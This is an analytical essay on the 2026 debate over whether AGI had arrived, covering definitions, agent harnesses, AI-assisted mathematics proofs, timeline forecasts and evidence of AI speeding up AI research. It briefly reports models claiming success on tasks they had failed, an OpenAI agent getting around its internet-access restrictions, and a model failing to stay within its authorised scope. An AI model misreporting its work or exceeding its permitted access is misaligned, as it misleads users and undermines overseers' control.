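People were announcing AGI months before GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. In January, the novelist Robin Sloan argued that the key word in AGI is "general" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Landmark systems such as AlphaGo each had a particular purpose, but language models did not, so he thought generality had been achieved. *2026*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, called agents that work for long periods "functionally AGI", with coding agents as the first example.

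The policy analyst Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and asked for clearer milestones.

Sloan was describing how many kinds of tasks a model can do, while OpenAI's definition is about how well it does them. A system could attempt nearly all office jobs and still be bad at most of them. Much of the year's argument came from people using "AGI" for both.

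### Minimum viable AGI

Gordon Seidoh Worley, who had followed the debate about AGI for 25 years, wrote one of the clearest statements of the first kind. Worley (2026), in *AGI is Here*, tried to recall what he would have expected of an AGI in 2018, before GPT-2. He listed four abilities:

- thinking, including new reasoning;
- planning, including plans for things nobody has done before;
- achieving goals, including smaller goals that the system sets for itself;
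- enough flexibility to "meaningfully attempt" most tasks that a person can do.

Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 about two weeks earlier, and he thought both models clearly had the first three. The fourth was debatable because they couldn't, for example, make a peanut butter sandwich, but he thought this was more a limitation of "their harnesses" than of the models. He was confident that the same models could make one given a few weeks and some advances in robotics, though perhaps at great expense. He called the result "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to deserve the name, though it still lacked continual learning and a body.

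This is close to the idea of a prototype AGI, and Worley claimed that it already existed. The sandwich is a poor example, because advances in robotics are not a change to the harness. The word "attempt" is a bigger problem. In 2023, BabyAGI would accept almost any goal and write something about it, so the fourth test depends almost entirely on what counts as a meaningful attempt.

One reader complained that Worley gave no examples for the other three abilities either. Worley first replied that most people could see for themselves, and later said that he was reporting a strong feeling, not making a rigorous argument. His evidence came from using the models for his own programming. With several hundred lines of standing instructions and a prompt of a few hundred words, they could finish many software tasks in one go and get many others 80% done. They could also work for hours or days towards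 a goal that was easy to measure. But they still needed a lot of his help with large reorganisations of a program, which didn't fit in the context window.

### Would better harnesses be enough?

Some commenters on *AGI is Here* made the strong version of the claim that AGI could be assembled from existing models. One called AGI "latent", meaning that no existing model was an AGI but a sufficiently advanced harness around current models could imitate one well enough. Duraisamy (2026) had similar hopes for large teams of agents. He dismissed most 2025 agents as a "glorified wrapper", but expected a great change from running about a hundred copies of Opus 4.6 together, with tools and some copies arguing against others.

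Another commenter guessed that if models stayed at their current level and people kept improving the harnesses, the result would be a borderline version of an AI that could reflect on its work and crudely improve itself. It would consist of a planning agent, several worker agents and an agent that watches for loops, and it would learn by updating its notes and saved skills. The commenter expected it to be worse than people at improving itself and too weak to set off a runaway process.

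The Darwin Gödel Machine had already done a narrow version of this, using a coding benchmark to measure which changes helped. It is much less clear how a system would judge changes to its work as, say, a school administrator. The commenter also distrusted the guess because the same reasoning would have predicted such a system a year earlier. That failed prediction is some evidence that the models lacked an ability that harnesses couldn't supply.

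A third commenter suggested that this ability might be continual learning. The commenter said that the models needed help with tasks that would take a person more than about 12 hours, and that they couldn't keep learning. The commenter suspected that these two limits were largely the same problem, since a model that runs out of context loses track of a long job. In this view, continual learning requires a change to the models' design, which might take six months or six years. The mixed results from Epoch AI's card game and from NetHack don't settle whether this view is right.

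The most concrete complaint came from a reader who was trying to extract sections from books and reformat them. The models didn't follow numbered instructions, and reported success whether or not they had succeeded. The reader suggested that Worley had mistaken "an LLM plus a LW [LessWrong] user piloting it patiently" for an AGI. Others replied that the reader should use a better product, such as Claude Code or Codex. They may have been right, but a believer can blame any failure on the software around the model, so the explanation only counts if somebody does the same job with better software and it works.

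Other objectors wanted a higher standard. One commenter in *AGI is Here* quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who defines AGI as a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running a company or learning new skills. No system had spent years successfully running a company, but even a system good enough to do so would need years to show it, and the models were only two weeks old.

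In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd answered the argument about harnesses. He thought some of the gaps were in the models' raw skills. He also argued that even if only the scaffolding were missing, building it would be a large part of the work, and there is no AGI until somebody has done it. The scaffolding argument is a good reply to people who said that AGI had arrived, but it doesn't refute the claim that somebody could build one soon. His point about raw skills is more important for that claim.

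### Huang's billion-dollar app and Brockman's 70 to 80%

In March, Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. According to R&D World, he defined AGI as an agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app is popular only briefly. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

Making a billion-dollar app is a strange test of generality because success depends so much on luck. If people set a million equally capable agents to making apps, one might succeed while the rest failed. The test also requires only one success, while a general worker has to cope with whatever comes up. Fortune (2026) reported that, days before the podcast came out, Google DeepMind researchers including Shane Legg had proposed a more scientific way to measure progress towards AGI, based on research in psychology.

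Soon afterwards, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Alex Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he agreed with Huang. Brockman answered that he was "basically like 70-80% there". He defined AGI as AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do with a computer, though much better at some than at others, and he expected it within the next couple of years.

The percentage is a judgment rather than a measurement, and Brockman himself said that deciding where to draw the line was more a matter of feeling than science. It is also little help in predicting dates, because the last fifth could take longer than the first four-fifths if it consists of the tasks that models are worst at.

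Brockman said that over the previous two years progress had stopped being "just about the model" and had also come to depend on the harness, which determines how the model gets its context, what actions it can take and how the loop works. OpenAI had several slightly different harnesses and was merging them into one for all kinds of computer work. But when Kantrowitz asked why agents had improved so sharply in December 2025, Brockman mainly credited better base models, and he expected much better ones in 2026. His view is therefore closer to the weakest reading of the assembly claim than to the strong one.

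In September, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said of Astra that he personally thought AGI had been reached. In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI a "blurry thing" with no single moment of arrival. He thought it mattered whether a system could learn from its user and adapt, and considered it a detail whether it stored memories in its weights or in a scratchpad. He found it remarkable how far AI had got by writing things down, though storing a user's preferences is easier than getting better at the job.

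Daniel Miessler, who in 2023 had forecast AGI for 2025 to 2028, thought it had arrived in July. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler (2026) credited Claude Tag, an Anthropic product. He still defined AGI as a system that can replace an average knowledge worker. He considered such jobs a solid test of generality because they involve dozens or hundreds of unpredictable small tasks a week. This is a better test than Huang's because one can look for employers who no longer need the worker.

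### Marcus's reply and the search for a test

After Astra's release, Huang declared in a post that AGI had arrived, as he had before, but this time he didn't define it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive.

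Huang had a clear financial interest in saying that AGI had arrived. His company, Nvidia, had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and held $99 billion in shares of its customers, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). That interest is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed a test made up of ten very different tasks. AGI Society reports that they would take success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, gives three of the tasks: mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film, and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.

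Forrester, a research and consulting firm, objected that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The objection is fair for the screenplay, since hardly any well-educated adults could write one. The list is still useful because Marcus and Brundage fixed the tasks and the pass mark in advance, and a system can fail two tasks and still pass.

Forrester concluded that AGI had arrived but was "just barely competent". Its criteria, published in August 2025, were learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building software tools. It gave Astra credit for writing its own Python libraries during the ARC-AGI-3 games, but noted that what Astra learned was lost when the run ended. It also found collaboration weak, because current systems don't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

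That description of Astra is sensible, but the AGI label is harder to accept. A system at the first of Forrester's four stages of AGI only has to work in a specific domain under close supervision, and most people would call such a system narrow.

In a lecture in October 2025, Marcus had also argued that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, while language models rely on one method. He recommended building hybrid systems instead. Like Chollet's, this objection counts much more against a language model alone than against an assembled system.

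Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested looking at real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real rates by about one point. If investors expected AI to produce growth of 10% a year, real rates would be far higher than they were in September 2026. Real rates had risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added very little. Two MIT economists found that long-term US government bond yields had fallen slightly around major model releases.

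Investors with a lot of money at stake evidently did not expect AI to replace most office workers soon. They may have been wrong, and a real AGI might spread through the economy slowly.

### How much supervision the work still needs

Brockman told Kantrowitz that around December 2025, the share of a person's tasks that new models could do rose from about 20% to about 80%. His example was a website that had taken him months to build while he was learning to program. For much of 2025, a model needed about four hours and several prompts to build it, but in December it needed one prompt. An engineer at OpenAI could now also give a model a design document for difficult systems software and have it write the program, test its speed and improve it.

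These are examples chosen by someone selling the product, and both are programming. Worley's experience suggests that they are realistic for that kind of work. But even if the 80% figure is right for a whole job, it doesn't amount to replacing the employee. Suppose that all the tasks take equally long and the AI does 80% of them instantly. The employee then finishes the work five times as fast. If checking each result takes a tenth of the time that the task used to take, the gain falls to

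1 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 3.6.

An employer might need far fewer people after such a change, so the economic effect could be enormous even if no system met the remote-worker standard.

Checking can also take much more than a tenth of the time. Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours. This was one task for one user, with a model that was no longer the best. But the task needs no expertise, and a person who has to watch an assistant throughout saves little or no time.

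Astra was supposed to be much better at this. Brockman told Stratechery that computer use had crossed a threshold, because an agent that can operate a screen, keyboard and mouse doesn't need a special connection to each program. This matters for the claim that a prototype could be assembled from existing models, since one general tool could replace hundreds of specialised ones. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line.

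A 72.6% success rate would be far more valuable to an employer if the agent can tell when it has failed. A person then has to deal only with the 27 or so failed tasks in every hundred. If the agent reports success every time, as the reader with the books complained, someone has to check all hundred. The scores don't distinguish between these two cases.

In *AI #197*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, Zvi judged that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was smarter but had become worse in many ways that matter for everyday use. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. This is one experienced user's opinion, but it fits the gap between Astra's scores in mathematics and on office work.

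OpenAI also expected to supervise its own research agents. In the spring, Brockman described an automated researcher that the company planned for the autumn. He compared it to a junior researcher, who will probably go down an unhelpful path if left alone too long, so experienced people would set the direction and review the results. Such a system could speed up AI research a great deal, but people would still decide what is worth doing. AI would have to take over that part of the job for the fastest forecasts to come true.

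### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics produced much stronger evidence. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Several more results followed in November, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the main ones. This is how far people had checked them at the latest reports, which for Navier–Stokes date from 10 September and for the others from late November:

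| Result | AI system and people | State of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem | Unreleased OpenAI model; Astra formalised the proof | Awaiting independent scrutiny |
| Standard Model of particle physics on a grid | Astra, with a strategy from the physicist Nathaniel Craig | Formal proofs in Lean; important questions still open |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with the mathematician Levent Alpöge | Passed independent formal checks |
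| VP and VNP are different | Separate proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI | Passed in Lean; meaning of Anthropic's statements checked only by AI |
| A quantum theory of gravity | Astra, with the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran | Unverified and contested |

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed, is the most important. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent about six weeks on it with Claude and released some 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library confirmed both the statement and the proof the next day. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland had finished a series of independent checks by 27 November, according to Inc. Russia. A later version has only about 76,000 lines, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. The Clay Mathematics Institute,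 which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as open.

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the right thing. Suppose someone wants to prove the famous unsolved conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the Lean definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, Lean would accept a trivial proof that writes each even number as 1 plus an odd number. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians checked that the statement matched one the Lean community had already vetted. For Anthropic's proof about VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem that many researchers suspected were different, only AI systems had judged whether the formal statements meant what they should.

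The Riemann proof is very hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat what people have written, since nobody had written a proof in 167 years. Even if Claude only combined known techniques, as human mathematicians often do, succeeding after so many people had failed would be an achievement. Whether the proof also contains a deep new idea should become clearer as mathematicians write readable versions of it.

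It is less clear how much of the originality came from the AI. Craig supplied the strategy for the Standard Model result and Astra led the detailed proof work, so the result is better evidence that Astra can carry out a plan than that it can think of one. Craig also called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". The gravity paper would come closest to Hassabis's standard of inventing general relativity, but physicists haven't confirmed it, and Chandrasekaran, who also works at OpenAI, wrote it with Astra.

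These results support part of the assembly claim. A language model joined to a proof checker can search for a very long time without keeping its mistakes, because the checker rejects them. People outside the big companies can use the same method, and VentureBeat reports that a 16-year-old solved several open problems in combinatorics with an AI pipeline she ran from her laptop. The Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence for what outsiders could build, because it came from a model that was more capable than Astra and that only OpenAI could use.

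Few jobs have an automatic checker like Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs. Brockman told Kantrowitz that a poem is much harder to grade than a mathematics or programming problem.

Elon Musk nevertheless responded to the Riemann proof by declaring that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not say which model he meant. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. LeCun's example involves physical skill, which many definitions of AGI leave out, but it also involves how quickly a person learns something new, which a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't test.

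## The forecasts at the end of 2026 and the record of earlier ones

Hardly anyone had forecast the mathematical results of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. If Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, counts as a solution, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

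### Current forecasts

At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had a median of late 2029 for an automated coder, and his colleague Eli Lifland had a median of early 2032. An automated coder arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the two medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, and he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that cut alone brings his date forward by log₂(3) × 4 ≈ 6 months, so perhaps a third of the change in his median came from his revised view of what an automated coder needs.

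By August the AI Futures Project preferred another method, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have. It now extended the trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20. He assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months:

```
doublings needed = log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2
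waiting time     = 4.2 × 5 months           ≈ 21 months  → May 2028
```

In November the dates moved much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

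Demis Hassabis' date of 2028 or 2029 is also recent. Tom's Guide reports that in December 2025 he still put AGI five to ten years away. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he has suggested training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it works out general relativity. This test can't be run on an ordinary model, because its training text includes later physics.

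OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but it attached no probability to this target. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares two forecasts: the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and a survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute, which defines AGI in detail.

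| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of about 2054 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April to May 2026 | AI outdoes a professional in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
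| Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
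| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| AI Futures authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures authors | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |

### Why the dates run from 2027 to 2050

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. An AI that writes all of a company's code could arrive years before one that can also do the work of its lawyers. Clark and OpenAI were forecasting only the automation of AI research, which companies have a strong incentive to automate first.

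The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. If the condition is met, there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, so the overall chance is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the median without the condition would be later. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions don't combine exactly. The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and their dates would be later without that assumption.

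Differences in definition don't explain the largest gap in the table. The last AI Futures milestone is stricter than the institute's, since it requires AI to beat top experts at virtually everything, yet AI Futures gives it roughly even odds of being reached before 2028. The institute's survey is half a year older, which explains some of the gap, but Kokotajlo already expected automated coding in 2028 when the surveyed experts answered.

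The most important disagreement is probably about whether AI will speed up its own development. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is 20 years of work away at the historical pace. Without any speed-up, the work takes 20 years and AGI arrives in 2046. If the pace is already double the historical one and stays there, the work takes ten years. If the pace starts at double and then doubles every year, the work takes about three years. People who agree about today's systems can therefore make forecasts that are 17 years apart.

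### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although it used its own models to make the ratings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides much more detailed evidence, based on an 11-week investigation of internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff.

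Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes the main findings. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

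Outsiders can't properly check that last step. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes would help others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

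Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. This is weak evidence by itself. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and pointed out that people struggle to judge this kind of speed-up accurately.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, approached the number from the other side and asked how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Her calculation has three steps:

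1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If each contributed one unit a year, doubling the total from two to four with no extra growth in compute would require three units from better methods. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Researchers need computers for experiments as well as their own time. She assumes that the two matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of labour when the computers stay the same. A factor of 2 to 3 in output then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
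3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. This brings her estimate to about 10.

The result is close to the 12 that the staff reported, but it is sensitive to the square root assumed in the second step. Neither number is well established, which makes their agreement less impressive.

The pace could also have risen for other reasons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found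 strong signs of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models.

Naam's main evidence is the success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for their agents on tasks inside the companies. He calculates that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment for unclear tasks and broken tools) and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that convert capability scores into METR's time horizons are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

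METR's use of newcomers to time its tasks could explain up to a tenfold difference, which still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also found that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

Both sets of results can be right. METR was told that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers. An assistant that reliably finishes 16-minute jobs can save a researcher a lot of time, even though it could not replace one. Naam's figures are therefore a stronger objection to the claim that AI will soon do research alone than to the claim that it already speeds research up. They also count against an assembled prototype, which has to work without a researcher deciding what to do next.

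### From a doubled pace to a date of 2027

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. AI Futures inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and used several methods to estimate what would follow. Simple extensions of the trends put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full AI Futures model, which also includes the effect of AI speeding up later progress, gave a median of February 2027.

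To get the February date, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI had already sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. But in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. The date therefore comes from rare results of a model that had just made a bad prediction, and they could not establish why the prediction was wrong. When they also required the speed-up in May 2026 to match their estimate of 1.2, the dates moved later.

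The simpler methods don't have this problem, but they are less independent of one another than they look. Several use Anthropic's own figures on staff productivity or automation, so if the company overestimates these, those methods will tend to be wrong at the same time.

A faster pace would still make 2028 more plausible to people who think a prototype needs better models than today's. By Aguirre's estimate, there was time for one or two more generations by the end of 2028, and doubling the pace would allow two to four. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express, though they may not all be large enough improvements to count as generations.

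### How earlier forecasts did

Benjamin Todd had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and made formal forecasts that he could later check. These are some of the forecasts in his review, with others from the same period:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
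| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's yearly revenue rate, combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Leading AI company's yearly revenue rate | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd was more optimistic than most people about progress on FrontierMath, but he still greatly underestimated it. He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also hadn't realized how quickly a score can climb from a low base. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes no longer to rise from 10% to 20% than from 2% to 4%.

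Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

One could apply the same threefold stretch to longer forecasts. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer. Tripling the 12 months gives January 2029. But the rule comes from short-range forecasts, and there is little reason to expect the same ratio for predictions of AGI.

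Todd was grading his own work, and most of these forecasts were about test scores or revenue. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on employment or GDP by this point, and there haven't been any. The record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on benchmarks, but a weaker reason to distrust the experts' forecast of 2050, which depends on whether AI can do nearly all office work and at what cost.

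*AI 2027* is harder to grade because it was never meant as a middle forecast. *Introducing AI 2027*, published at its release, suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In February 2026, its authors judged that events had moved at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, and by August they had raised this to 70–90%. The speed-up of AI research was still well behind schedule in August, but in November, after METR's report, they calculated that it was five months ahead. Real progress over three months can explain little of that change, so most of it must come from how poorly anyone could measure the speed-up before.

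Forecasts of AGI itself have instead been too early. Miessler put a 60% probability on 2025, which was also the most likely year in Legg's 2009 forecast. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is nearly due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but argues that it is unlikely to come true and that it would have been better to include intermediate predictions that people could check along the way.

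The *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions every year. According to Lee, it counted two of its previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and it has a sensible rule that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. The rule won't help with "AGI 2027", because someone will be able to claim success whatever happens, as Huang and Musk already have.

Forecasts can underestimate how fast AI abilities will improve and still predict AGI too early. A benchmark usually measures something that models are getting good at, while AGI also depends on whatever they are worst at, such as learning on the job. Public forecasts of AGI also skew early because someone who expects it in 2060 has less reason to announce it.

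### Why Metaculus moved the other way

In October 2025, Metaculus' forecast date for weakly general AI, the lower of its two bars, was October 2027. By July 2026, it had slipped ten months to 23 August 2028, even though AI had beaten most forecasts of its abilities in the meantime.

Over the same period, the site's users moved their date for the first general AI system, the higher bar, from June 2033 to October 2032. A general rise in scepticism about AI should have delayed both dates, so it probably doesn't explain why the other one moved later.

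It helps to look at the waiting time. The lower bar was about 24 months away in October 2025 and about 25 months away in July 2026. This is what one would expect of an event with a constant chance of happening each month, here about 3% (1 − 0.5^(1/24)), whatever AI companies release in the meantime. The requirements suggest why it might behave like that:

- The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. Companies train on enormous amounts of web text, so a more capable model is not more likely to meet this condition, and an outsider can hardly check it.
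- Companies have little commercial reason to make a model pass for a person, or to organise the Turing test.
- Somebody has to run *Montezuma's Revenge* under the stated limit on playing time.
- One system has to do all of this.

The date is therefore at least partly a forecast of when somebody will run and document four old tests on one model. This explanation fits the numbers better than a decline in expected ability, but it is not certain. The date for the higher bar moved earlier even though that bar also includes a Turing test, perhaps because a delay in organising tests matters less to a forecast for the 2030s. A company could largely settle the question by leaving the SAT exams out of a model's training data and entering the model for all four tests. If it failed the Turing test, the delay would look more like a real gap in ability.

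Both Metaculus dates also come from before GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's mathematics, so they don't show how its users reacted to either.

### Pauses and withheld models

The AI Futures forecasts are for what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but AI companies sometimes slowed it in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

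A forecast that assumes no slowdown has to be adjusted for the chance of pauses like these. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone sees a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 15% chance if companies or governments slow things substantially. If they put the chance of such a slowdown at 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.15 ≈ 47%. A reader who mistook the 60% for the overall chance would be too confident by 13 points.

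The condition also gives forecasters an excuse. If 2027 ends without a superhuman researcher, the forecast could have been wrong, or the pauses could have delayed the milestone. A few weeks of interrupted training should cause a delay of about the same length, and probably less, because researchers can carry on with other work. Only a much larger slowdown could excuse a miss of a year. METR's measurements through October 2026, after several of these interruptions, still showed progress at about twice the old rate.

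When a company withholds a model, development can continue without the public seeing it. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed fairly quickly. *2027*, a post on a personal blog, dates an OpenAI system card to 17 November and says the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff were working with models that outsiders could not buy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

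Forecasts that depend on a public release are the most affected when companies keep models internal. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a publicly released model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and that forecast could fail even if a laboratory were running such a model internally. A forecast about the AI Futures milestones could come true without the public knowing, at least until the company disclosed it or let an organisation like METR examine the model.
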